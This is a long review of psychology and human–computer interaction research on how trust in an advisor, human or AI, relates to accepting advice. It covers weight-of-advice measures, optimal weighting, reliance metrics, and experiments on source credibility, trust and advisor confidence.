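# Trust in an Advisor and the Acceptance of Advice, from Human Advisors to AI

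## How trust and advice-taking are defined and measured

Advice-taking is how a person uses someone else's recommendation when making their own judgment, as when a patient weighs a surgeon's opinion against what she has read. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly with human advisors. Researchers on human–computer interaction have since borrowed their methods to study advice from algorithms and AI systems. Both groups offer trust in the source as one of the main explanations of why people follow some advice and disregard the rest.

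"Trust" can mean a good opinion of an advisor or just the act of following his advice. But someone may follow a source she distrusts because she has nothing better, or think highly of an advisor and still keep her own answer. Experimenters therefore usually start from behaviour, which they can observe, and treat trust as one possible cause of it.

### The judge-advisor system

The standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The "judge", here called the decision-maker, receives the advice and gives the final answer. She first estimates an unknown quantity on her own. She then sees an estimate of the same quantity from an advisor, who may be another person, a group or an algorithm. Finally, she gives a second estimate, which can be her first number, the advisor's or any other.

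Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, describe a typical experiment, which Yaniv and Kleinberger published in 2000. Undergraduates answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Dead Sea scrolls were discovered. For each question, they then saw someone else's estimate and answered again. They earned 12 shekels for taking part and one more for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They received the advice whether they wanted it or not, and they could not talk to the advisor.

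Researchers need a person's first estimate to tell whether advice influenced the final answer, because someone whose answer is close to the advice may have agreed with it from the start. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which applied the method to predictions from a statistical model, gives the example of two people whose final predictions are both close to the model's, although only one of them started far away and moved toward it.

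With that record, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 400 coins, hears 600 from an advisor, and settles on 460. Her estimate moved by 60, out of the 200 that separated it from the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 60/200 = 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the advice. Her final estimate is a weighted average of the advice and her first estimate: 0.3 × 600 + 0.7 × 400 = 460.

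The weight falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when they overshoot it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an estimate that this happens in fewer than 5% of cases. A more awkward problem is that the formula divides by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. If the two are equal, the weight is undefined, and if they are close, small changes produce extreme weights. For example, a person who says 400, hears 404 and rounds to 410 has a weight of 2.5. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, attribute several measurement problems to ratio formulas of this type. They propose estimating the influence of each source by regression over many judgments instead.

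### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

Researchers mostly report the average weight, which in laboratory studies is usually below one half. An average of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way to the advice, or from seven who ignore it and three who adopt it, in which case nobody is near the average. Real data fall between these two cases. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, people kept their own estimate or adopted the advisor's in close to 50% of cases, averaged the two in about 20%, and used some other blend in the rest (reported in Bednarik and Schultze, 2015, *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*).

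Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, built a statistical model around this pattern. In its first stage the decision-maker makes a discrete choice to decline the advice (weight 0), adopt it (weight 1) or compromise. Only if she compromises does a second stage follow, in which she settles on a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among those who compromise

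An example with invented figures shows why it is useful to separate these responses. Suppose 35% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it, and 55% compromise, giving it an average weight of 0.4. The overall average is 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.32. When the experimenter introduces the advisor as an expert, the average rises to 0.40. Another 20% of the sample, who would otherwise have declined, may now compromise with the same average weight of 0.4. Or the same people may decline as before, while the compromisers raise their average weight to 0.55. Anyone who explains advice-taking by trust has to specify which change they predict, and the overall average does not show which one occurred.

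In the 2026 conference paper *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and participants differed a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. These results are compatible with Soll and Larrick's figures, because "compromise" covers every blend, including the even split. They also mean that a low average weight on advice often reflects a large group who did not change their estimates at all.

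A person can use advice and still have a weight of zero. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments in which they varied how far the advice lay from the first estimate. People were especially likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was very close to it, but close advice also made them more confident in their answer. They had used the advice as confirmation, yet the weight is zero whenever the estimate doesn't change. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* argues more generally that a single best guess leaves out the probabilities a person attaches to all the other possible answers, and that advice can change those probabilities without changing the guess.

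People may move towards advice without trusting the advisor. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, relate advice-taking to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards any number in view, even a random one that people have no reason to trust. Politeness may also play a part. Harvey and Fischer found in 1997 that even experienced participants moved somewhat towards the advice of novices, and the researchers interpreted this as reluctance to turn down help. To isolate trust, an experiment therefore has to compare responses to the same numerical advice from advisors whom participants trust to different degrees.

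### How much weight advice deserves

Judging whether a given weight is too low or too high also requires a standard, which a short derivation provides for numerical estimates.

Write σJ for the typical size of the decision-maker's error and σA for the advisor's (strictly, the standard deviations of their errors). If the decision-maker gives the advice a weight w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own first error plus w times the advisor's. Assume that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so that the size and direction of one reveal nothing about the other. The expected squared error of the final estimate is then

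(1 − w)²σJ² + w²σA²

To find the lowest point, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero: −2(1 − w)σJ² + 2wσA² = 0. The solution is

best weight = σJ² / (σJ² + σA²)

If the decision-maker's estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is one half. Researchers therefore treat averages well below one half as a sign of egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own estimate more weight than an equally good estimate from someone else. If the advice is the mean of estimates from four independent people, each as accurate as the decision-maker, its squared error is a quarter of hers and the best weight is 0.8. A decision-maker who gives this advice a weight of 0.5 is discounting it, even though she weights it equally with her own estimate.

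The same formula gives the increase in error from misplaced trust. Let σJ = 1 and σA = 2, so the advisor's typical error is twice the decision-maker's. The best weight on the advice is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

| Weight given to the advice | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 (best) | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (split the difference) | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 4.00 |

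A weight of 0.8 would be ideal if the advisor were the better of the two by the same margin. A decision-maker who uses it because she wrongly believes the advisor is better ends up with more than two and a half times the squared error she would have had without advice. Ignoring a poor advisor is not the best policy either, since even this advisor reduces the squared error by a fifth when the advice is given the right weight. In general, advice reduces the error at any positive weight below twice the best one, and increases it above that.

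Too little trust can increase error just as much as too much trust. With σJ = 2 and σA = 1, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.80. A decision-maker who gives it a weight of only 0.2 again has a squared error of 2.60.

In practice, people have to estimate the two accuracies. Bednarik and Schultze, who derive the same best weight, calculated how good that estimate must be. A decision-maker whose typical error is one and a half times the advisor's can misjudge their relative accuracy by 50% in either direction, weight the estimates accordingly, and still do better than by averaging. When the two accuracies differ little, or the difference is hard to detect, averaging is safer. People very often choose one estimate outright, but this is rarely the best strategy, because a person who picks the wrong one loses the whole benefit of the other. This result assumes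 that neither party has a systematic bias.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Averaging works because errors cancel, and they cancel best when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the jar holds 500 coins, guesses of 400 and 600 average out exactly right. Guesses of 560 and 600 average 580, which is further from the truth than 560 alone. When the errors have a correlation ρ, the expected squared error gains an extra term, 2w(1 − w)ρσJσA. For two people with typical errors of 1, an even split then gives an expected squared error of (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.50 with independent errors, 0.75 with a correlation of one half, and 1.00, no gain, when their errors are perfectly correlated. For the weaker advisor in the table, a correlation of one half lowers the best weight from 0.2 to zero.

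Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied advice-taking outside the laboratory, in a Norwegian television game. Contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and could consult friends and family, celebrities, or the average answer from viewers in their home town. On average, contestants moved more than halfway towards the advice, but their estimates hardly improved. Taking the exact average of their own estimate and the advice would hardly have helped either. Misconceptions shared by contestants and advisors may be part of the reason, but the observational data cannot establish this.

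People often overlook whether several advisors are independent of one another. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, attribute this to the fact that people can easily see agreement but usually have to infer its origin. In a study that made the origin obvious, participants judged a tennis doubles team's chances from the forecasts of two scouts, who had either each watched a different player or both watched the same two players. When the scouts had watched different players, participants rightly became more certain than either scout. The same problem arises with AI systems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that users can see that several systems agree but not whether the systems reached the answer independently or failed together.

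### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The best weight depends on how good the advisor's estimate is, which the decision-maker cannot observe directly, so giving weight to the advice involves trust. Organisational psychologists commonly define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which means letting one's own outcome depend on what the other does without being able to check or control it. A decision-maker who moves her estimate from 400 to 460 accepts this kind of risk, because the advisor may be wrong and the final answer is hers.

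Trust in an advisor can rest on a belief about the advisor's ability or intentions. Trust in competence is the expectation that the advisor can give accurate advice. Trust in motives is the expectation that the advisor means well by the advisee or shares the advisee's values. Bonaccio treated an advisor's expertise and intentions as separate factors in *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*.

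The derivation above can account for both competence and motives. A belief about competence is in effect a belief about σA. Doubtful motives add a bias in one direction, which σA leaves out, as when a financial adviser on commission overstates returns. If the advice runs too high by an amount b on average, the best weight becomes σJ²/(σJ² + σA² + b²). With both typical errors at 1, a bias of 2 cuts the best weight from one half to one sixth. But a decision-maker who knows the size and direction of the bias can subtract it and return to a weight of one half, so distrust of someone's motives is not always a reason to disregard their advice.

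Research on automation uses a slightly different definition. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the user's observable behavior. Researchers measure stated trust with rating scales. They measure reliance with the weight of advice or, for yes-or-no questions, the share of recommendations people accept.

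Usage varies. Some authors call the behaviour "demonstrated trust", and a headline about trust in AI may refer to either the attitude or the behaviour. The difference matters because the two don't always match. Raees and Papangelis give the example of a user who rates a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without having assessed its advice. Another user may think little of a system but have to rely on it. Experiments have found such gaps between ratings and behaviour, so a study that measures only one does not establish the other.

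### When advice is right or wrong

Many recommendations are yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a loan applicant will default or whether a mole is malignant. The decision-maker cannot move partway toward such advice, as she could with a numerical estimate, so she either accepts or rejects it. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

These simple definitions do not show whether the advice had any influence. Raees and Papangelis list the possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer under two ways of counting. Each way appears in ten of their 22 experiments.

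| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Judged by advice and final answer | Judged by first answer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | wrongly kept own answer |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | rightly followed the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | wrongly followed the AI |
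| right | wrong | right | appropriate | rightly kept own answer |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

In the top row, the person was wrong before she saw the advice. Calling this over-reliance blames the advice for a mistake she would have made alone. The stricter count, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. This isolates the advice's influence but discards much of the data, including every case in which a wrong recommendation reinforced someone's initial mistake.

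Neither over-reliance nor under-reliance, taken alone, indicates whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who rejects everything has no over-reliance at all. The ability in question is discrimination, and signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, provides a measure for it:

d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how trusting or suspicious she is.

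Suppose Anna accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while Ben accepts 70% and 30%. They are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, since Anna's d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and Ben's is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05. Ben over-relies half as often as Anna because he is harder to persuade, but he also rejects 30% of the right advice, while she rejects 10%. A warning label that made people like Anna respond like Ben would halve over-reliance but barely change discrimination.

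Whether Anna or Ben gets more answers right depends on how often the advisor is right. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so with an advisor who is right 90% of the time, Anna gets 85% right and Ben 70%. With an advisor who is right half the time, Anna gets 65% and Ben still gets 70%. A third person who accepts all of the 90% advisor's advice without reading it gets 90% right, more than Anna or Ben, despite no discrimination between right and wrong advice. Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report, can therefore be high even among people who would miss every error the system makes.

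### Noticing an error and correcting it

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Telling them apart depends first on what information a person has. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which discusses AI advice that combines several kinds of data, observes that people who see a recommendation without reasons can do little more than compare it with their own prior intuition. If that intuition is wrong in the same way as the advice, they will not notice the error.

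A person who notices an error in a system's advice may still accept it because she thinks the system is usually right, and more often than she is. Or she may reject the advice but fail to find the correct answer. This second problem doesn't arise in yes-or-no tasks, where rejecting one answer means giving the other, so experiments that use them can make people look more capable than they would be with an open question.

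Experimenters can see the difference if they ask participants whether each piece of advice is right and separately record their final answers. Suppose a reader checks 100 AI answers that are all wrong, and recognises 60 of them as wrong. She defers to the system on 10 of these and replaces the other 50, but only 30 of her replacements are correct. She notices 60% of the errors, and 30% of her final answers are right. Her over-reliance is 50%, because she accepts the 40 errors she missed and the 10 on which she deferred. More time for checking might help with the 40 she missed, but it would help much less with the 20 she rejected without knowing the right answer.

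## The view that trust in the advisor decides acceptance

On this view, trust in the advisor determines how much of the advice people accept. People mostly seek advice on matters they know too little about, so they often can't check what the advisor tells them. A patient who can't verify a surgeon's reasoning, for example, can still form an opinion of the surgeon. If she believes that he knows his field and has her interests at heart, she follows his advice, and if she doubts either, she discounts it.

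If trust in the advisor decides acceptance, the same advice should have more effect when it comes from a source people trust. Anything that raises their trust should also raise acceptance, even if it has nothing to do with how good the advice is. Experimenters have found both effects, on topics as different as atomic submarines and the choice of a job candidate.

### The same article under different names

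Early evidence comes from research on source credibility, the extent to which an audience regards a source as trustworthy. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles on current controversies. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. In some booklets it was credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy five days earlier, and in others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either source could appear under either version.

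The students had also given their own opinions in the earlier survey, where the relevant questions were mixed with many unrelated ones. Hovland and Weiss could therefore measure how those opinions changed, much as later researchers did with numerical estimates. Among the 61 students who attended every session, the percentage of cases that moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage that moved away, was 23.0% when the article was attributed to a trustworthy source and 6.6% when it was attributed to an untrustworthy one.

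The students learned the facts equally well whether or not they trusted the source. On a quiz, they got 84.0% right for trustworthy sources and 81.5% for untrustworthy ones, a difference well within chance. So they were not less willing to accept the conclusions of distrusted sources simply because they had skipped those articles. They also judged the same article less fair, and its conclusion less justified, when they distrusted its source.

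The effect varied by topic. For the submarine article, the net shift was 36% with Oppenheimer's name and zero with Pravda's. For an article on the future of cinemas, the net shift was slightly smaller with *Fortune* magazine's name than with a gossip columnist's. Each of these figures comes from only 25 to 36 readings, so the differences between topics may be partly due to chance.

Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen to a net shift of about 12%, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss called this rise the "sleeper effect", a term from earlier work on army films. They suggested that readers remember an argument but gradually stop connecting it with the source that made them reject it. If so, distrust protects people from a bad source only while they have the source in mind.

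The experiment had no neutral source, a limitation that recurs in later work, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name increased the article's influence or Pravda's name reduced it. Hovland and Weiss favoured the second explanation. The experiment also doesn't separate the possible reasons for trusting a source. An American student in 1951 could have doubted Pravda's knowledge of American submarines or its honesty.

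### Trust between partners

In 2001, Sniezek and Van Swol brought trust into the judge-advisor system. They ran two experiments, one with strangers and one with people in ongoing relationships, in which decision-makers depended on advisors who knew more than they did. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reports that decision-makers in these experiments who trusted their advisors more were more likely to take their advice and more confident after using it.

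The link between trust and confidence matters because a person can become more confident without becoming more accurate. If a decision-maker takes wrong advice from someone she trusts, and trust has also made her more confident, she has a wrong answer and less reason to reconsider it.

Sniezek and Van Swol measured how much people trusted their advisors. White's 2005 study, which Haran and Weisel also describe, varied the reasons for trust by making advisors more or less expert and more or less benevolent. Benevolence increased advice-taking when the decision was emotionally difficult, while people valued expertise when the decision was emotionally easier. So a single rating of "trust" may cover different beliefs, and which of them matters can depend on the decision.

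### Competence and motives

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher proposed a model in 2003 in which these beliefs are separate routes to cooperation. People trust an advisor's competence when he has a good record, and his motives when he seems to share their values. Either kind of trust makes them more willing to follow his advice. In the model, trust in motives can also influence trust in competence, since people may judge an advisor's mistakes less harshly if they think he is on their side.

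Support for the model came from questionnaires. In two studies of a nuclear waste agency, for example, people's trust in the agency correlated at 0.66 and 0.68 with how much they thought it shared their values. But participants only gave ratings and did not have to use the agency's advice.

In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) tested the model on behaviour. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining, cycling and taking heroin. For each activity, participants saw one estimate from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation, and then gave their own. A computer drew each advisor's estimate at random around the true risk, with a typical error of 5% of the true figure for the better advisor and 20% for the worse. The government agency was the better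 advisor for half the participants and the consumer organisation for the rest.

In the first 16 trials, participants saw the true risk after each judgment, along with their own error, and could learn which advisor was usually closer. The remaining 16 trials had no feedback, so that reliance in them reflected what participants had already learned. (People can also judge an advisor's accuracy without any feedback, for instance by how often he agrees with them.)

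Participants had first completed a short questionnaire about their values, in which they said whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". They then saw a photograph of each advisor with a text about his or her values. One advisor had given the same answers as the participant to all five questions, and the other had given the opposite answers. The like-minded advisor was more accurate than the other for some participants and less accurate for others. Twyman and colleagues varied similarity of age and sex in the same way.

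Participants gave no first estimate, so there was no weight of advice to calculate. Instead, Twyman and colleagues measured which advisor the judgment was closer to:

relative reliance on the better advisor = distance from worse advice / (distance from worse advice + distance from better advice)

Suppose the better advisor says 104 deaths per million, the worse one says 84, and the participant answers 96. Her answer is 12 away from the worse advice and 8 away from the better, so her relative reliance is 12/20 = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean equal reliance. As long as her answer lies between the two pieces of advice, this measure equals the weight she gives to the better advice.

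In the trials without feedback, average reliance on the better advisor was 0.61 when that advisor was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organisation, both reliably above 0.5. Participants also favoured the advisor who shared their values and, to a lesser extent, the one who resembled them in age and sex. These effects added up, so shared values made about the same difference whether the like-minded advisor was the better or the worse of the two.

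The effect of values is the more important result for the trust view. Participants had seen 16 true answers and could judge the advisors on their record. An advisor's opinion on whether money matters gave them no further information about the risks of scuba diving, yet it influenced whose figures they used.

The effect of accuracy was in the right direction but small. The best weight on the better advisor follows from the formula for combining two independent, unbiased estimates, with the two advisors' errors in it:

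best weight = 20² / (20² + 5²) = 400/425 ≈ 0.94

Statisticians express the same point using precision, which is one divided by the squared error. The precisions here are 1/25 and 1/400, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the best weight for the better advisor is again 16/17, or 0.94. With a weight of 0.6, the typical error of the combined estimate is √(0.6² × 5² + 0.4² × 20²), or about 8.5% of the true risk. With the best weight, it is 4.9%. Using only the better advisor's estimate would have given 5%.

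Part of this gap may come from the measure. Participants could have their own ideas about how dangerous cycling is, and an answer far above or far below both pieces of advice gives a value near 0.5, whichever advisor the person prefers. Participants also had to work out each advisor's errors for themselves. Still, although one advisor's typical error was four times the other's, participants' answers were on average only about one and a half times as far from the worse advice as from the better.

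Participants' ratings of trust favoured the better advisor even less, at 0.57 and 0.55. Twyman and colleagues suggest that people may place their trust partly by intuition, with limited insight into what they are doing. Their other explanation is that the ratings may be a poorer measure, because participants made 16 judgments but gave only five ratings, from memory at the end. It is also unclear whether the two measures share a scale. Ratings of 4 and 3 on a seven-point scale give a relative trust of 4/7, or 0.57, but there is no clear reason why someone who gives those ratings should weight the advice in that proportion.

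In *Evaluating advisors*, Bonaccio and Dalal (2010) compared competence and motives with other reasons for preferring an advisor. They used policy capturing, in which participants judge descriptions whose features the researcher varies, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature affects their judgments. The descriptions covered the advisor's expertise, confidence and intentions, and whether other advisors were available. Participants had all the relevant information in one study and only some of it in the other.

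In both studies, expertise and good intentions contributed most to a favourable evaluation, and their lead over the other two characteristics was larger when information was missing. In her dissertation on the same four characteristics, Bonaccio reports that not knowing an advisor's expertise or intentions did the most damage, compared with having favourable information. So people apparently don't assume that an unknown advisor has the two qualities they care about most.

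Unlike Twyman and colleagues, Bonaccio and Dalal found that the two qualities reinforced each other. The formula for the best weight, with the advisor's bias included, suggests this could happen because skill is worth much less in an advisor who may be steering the decision-maker towards his own ends. If the decision-maker's typical error is 1 and the advisor has no bias, cutting the advisor's error from 2 to 0.5 raises the best weight from 0.20 to 0.80. With a bias of 2, the same improvement raises it only from 0.11 to 0.19.

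Participants in the London experiment had little reason to think this way. An advisor who disagrees with someone about money or the environment has no obvious motive to misstate the risk of rock climbing, and the feedback showed no consistent bias in either advisor. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an interaction, with 19 participants in each of eight groups. On the other hand, Bonaccio and Dalal's participants were evaluating advisors, which differs from moving an estimate towards their advice.

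### Advisors who show trust first

Haran and Weisel studied trust in the opposite direction, asking whether people follow an advisor more after the advisor has shown trust in them, even though this trust is not direct evidence of what the advisor knows about the question.

The experiment used the trust game, in which one player receives money or points and may pass some to another. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the recipient decides how much to return. In this version, future advisors received 10 points and could pass either all 10 or one. Advisors who passed all 10 had nothing left unless the recipient returned some. Each participant, as the recipient, learned what her advisor had chosen and then made a series of judgments with that advisor's advice. She decided how many points to return only after making these judgments.

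This design removes several sensible reasons for preferring the trusting advisor. He knew nothing about the participant, so his generosity did not reflect a judgment of her character. He earned a bonus for accurate advice and gained nothing if she followed it. Participants knew this, and both groups received the same advice.

The table gives the difference between a trusting and a distrusting advisor in each study. The effect size d is the difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

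| Study | Participants | Situation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 184 | Which of two colours fills more cells; advisor saw them for longer | 0.65 |
| 1B | 200 | Average of 100 numbers; advisor saw more of them | 0.59 |
| 2 | 404 in all | Same task; advisor better informed than participant | 0.66 |
| 2 | | Same task; advisor worse informed than participant | 0.63 |
| 3 | 609 in all | Advisor had trusted or distrusted the participant | 0.76 |
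| 3 | | Advisor had trusted or distrusted someone else | 0.43 |
| 3 | | A person other than the advisor had trusted or distrusted the participant | 0.19 (not significant) |
| 4 | 202 | Workplace scenario about hiring | 0.63 |

These effects are sizeable. In Study 1A, participants whose advisor disagreed with them switched to his answer 62.5% of the time if he had trusted them and 37.6% of the time if he had not.

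In Study 2, Haran and Weisel compared the weight each group gave the advice with the best possible weight. Participants saw 10 of the 100 numbers. The best weight was 0.72 when the advisor saw 20 numbers and 0.31 when he saw 5. When he saw 20, participants gave his advice too little weight, but those he had trusted came closer to the ideal. When he saw 5, those he had trusted gave his advice significantly too much weight, while those he had distrusted were close to the ideal. Participants also took the advisor's knowledge into account, but his show of trust increased his influence by about the same amount in both cases. It therefore reduced error when he was well informed and could increase it when he was not. In signal detection terms, trust made people more willing to accept advice but no better at telling which advice to accept.

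Study 3 tested whether people who have just been treated well are more open to advice from anyone. They apparently are not, because being trusted by someone other than the advisor had no significant effect. Seeing the advisor trust a stranger did have an effect, so participants seem to have drawn a conclusion about the advisor himself. However, this effect was not significantly larger than that of being trusted by a third party.

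People may conclude that a trusting advisor is more competent. Across the comparable conditions of Studies 1B, 2 and 3, participants credited the trusting advisor with about one more accurate answer out of eight than the distrusting advisor, though both gave the same advice. But in Study 1B alone, this difference was small and not significant, and participants still gave the trusting advisor more weight. Even among participants who rated the advice equally, the difference in weight was 0.13.

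Participants may also have followed the advice as a way of returning a favour. If so, one would expect those who sent back the most points to have followed the advice most closely, and in general they didn't. But this is weak evidence against the idea, because most people seem to have followed a convention about how much to return. In Study 1A, two thirds of those who had been trusted sent back exactly half.

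Study 4 asked about these motives directly, using a workplace scenario. Employed people in Israel imagined that a senior colleague either chose them to lead an important sales presentation or gave it to one of his own managers. The text explicitly said that his choice showed trust or distrust in them. A month later, the same colleague recommended one of two candidates for a design job. Participants he had trusted said they were more likely to follow his recommendation, and they rated him as more competent, honest and benevolent. They also felt much more inclined to do something for him in return. Haran and Weisel found the same pattern among 133 students. However, the participants were predicting their own behaviour, not making real hiring decisions.

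### What these designs can show about cause

Hovland and Weiss, Twyman and colleagues, and Haran and Weisel all chose which source or advisor each participant would encounter. They also kept the content of the advice the same or generated it by a fixed rule. Their results are therefore good evidence that facts about a source can change how much its advice influences people.

It is harder to show that trust produces the change. Experimenters can't set a participant's trust directly, so they change something they expect to affect it, such as a name, a track record or a gift of points, and each of these may also work in other ways. A participant who notices that the consumer organisation's figures are usually closer to the truth can rely on them more, as she would on the better of two thermometers, without having any attitude to the organisation. Twyman and colleagues call this behaviour "revealed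 trust". That is fine as a description, but if trust just means following the advice, it can't also explain why people follow it.

Separate ratings of trust help with this problem only if participants give them before responding to the advice. In the London experiment, participants rated their trust after the last judgment, so they may have inferred it from what they remembered doing. Haran and Weisel's participants judged the advisor's performance after they had used his advice, and may have adjusted that judgment to fit how they had used it. Study 4 avoids this difficulty because participants rated their colleague before he recommended anyone.

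Haran and Weisel then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. With four intermediate variables in the model, only perceived competence carried a significant part of the effect. Benevolence, integrity and the wish to reciprocate were so closely correlated that the analysis could hardly separate their effects. Combined into one measure, they also carried a significant part, though this result fell just short of significance among the students. In both samples, Haran and Weisel measured these attitudes but did not manipulate them, and they acknowledge that some other factor might have shaped both the attitudes and the response to the advice.

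These experiments also don't show whether trust raises acceptance or distrust lowers it. Haran and Weisel compared a generous partner with a stingy one, and Twyman and colleagues compared an advisor who agreed with the participant on everything with one who agreed on nothing. Like Hovland and Weiss, they had no neutral advisor. If most of the difference comes from distrust, a manager who wants people to take his advice should focus more on not slighting them than on showing confidence in them.

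Sniezek and Van Swol's results are open to more doubt, because the researchers measured trust as it arose. Decision-makers may have followed advisors because they trusted them, or reported trust because they had followed them. Something about the advisors may also have encouraged both. Sah et al. (2013) note that advisors' confidence in these early studies occurred naturally and often accompanied accuracy. An advisor who knew the answer could sound confident, and his partner could then trust him and take his advice without the trust causing her to take it. In a later experiment of the same type, trust again correlated with accepting the advice, but it no longer significantly predicted acceptance when the model included the advisor's confidence.

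## The view that confidence and signs of quality decide acceptance

That later experiment, which Van Swol and Sniezek published in 2005, supports a rival view of advice-taking. On this view, people respond to how unsure they are themselves and to whatever signs of quality they can see when the advice arrives, such as how sure the advisor sounds or whether someone has introduced him as an expert. A patient may follow a surgeon because he speaks without hesitation, because he is a professor, and because she has no idea what to do. If asked, she will probably say that she trusts him, but her trust comes from the same signs, so anyone who already knew about them could predict her decision about as well without asking.

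### Trust and confidence in the same regression

Van Swol and Sniezek examined five factors that might lead a decision-maker to match an expert advisor's answer: her trust in him, his confidence, his accuracy, any earlier relationship between them, and her power to set his payment. Her trust and his confidence both correlated with matching, but only his confidence was a significant predictor in a stepwise regression on all five factors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that written statements of confidence had the most effect even though the pairs interacted face to face.

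In a second experiment, which had no decision-maker or advisor roles, the less expert member of each pair expressed more trust in their partner than the more expert member did. So a trust rating may partly reflect the rater's own lack of expertise.

The regression is weak evidence that trust adds nothing once the advisor's confidence is known, because stepwise regression is a poor tool for this question. The software first selects the predictor most strongly correlated with the outcome, then adds another only if it significantly improves the prediction. When two predictors overlap, the procedure attributes any predictive power they share to the one selected first.

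An invented example shows how this can hide a real cause. Suppose that trust alone causes acceptance, and that an advisor's confidence works only by raising trust. A person's actual trust correlates at 0.6 with acceptance and at 0.8 with the advisor's confidence. Researchers can't observe actual trust, so they use a questionnaire, which correlates with it at 0.7. They will then find these correlations:

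| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Confidence and acceptance | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Trust rating and acceptance | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Confidence and trust rating | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

Confidence enters the regression first and explains 23% of the variation in acceptance. Adding the trust rating raises this to 26%, but with 60 pairs of participants the improvement is not significant (p ≈ 0.11). The procedure therefore stops with confidence as the only predictor, even though confidence affects acceptance only through trust.

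There is no evidence that this happened in the 2005 study, and confidence may have persuaded people directly. Overlapping measures were also a problem in Haran and Weisel's workplace study, where benevolence, integrity and the wish to reciprocate showed an effect only when combined. A better test is to set the advisor's confidence experimentally.

### Taking confidence as a sign of accuracy

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating an advisor's confidence as a sign of accuracy. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested it in three experiments in which college students compared fictional financial advisors. As Sah and colleagues describe the design, two advisors always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and both were right in 18 cases out of 24. One stated confidence 15 percentage points higher than the other, for example 80%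 rather than 65%. Students preferred the more confident advisor. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone explained that people credit such an advisor with more correct judgments and more knowledge, even when he has neither.

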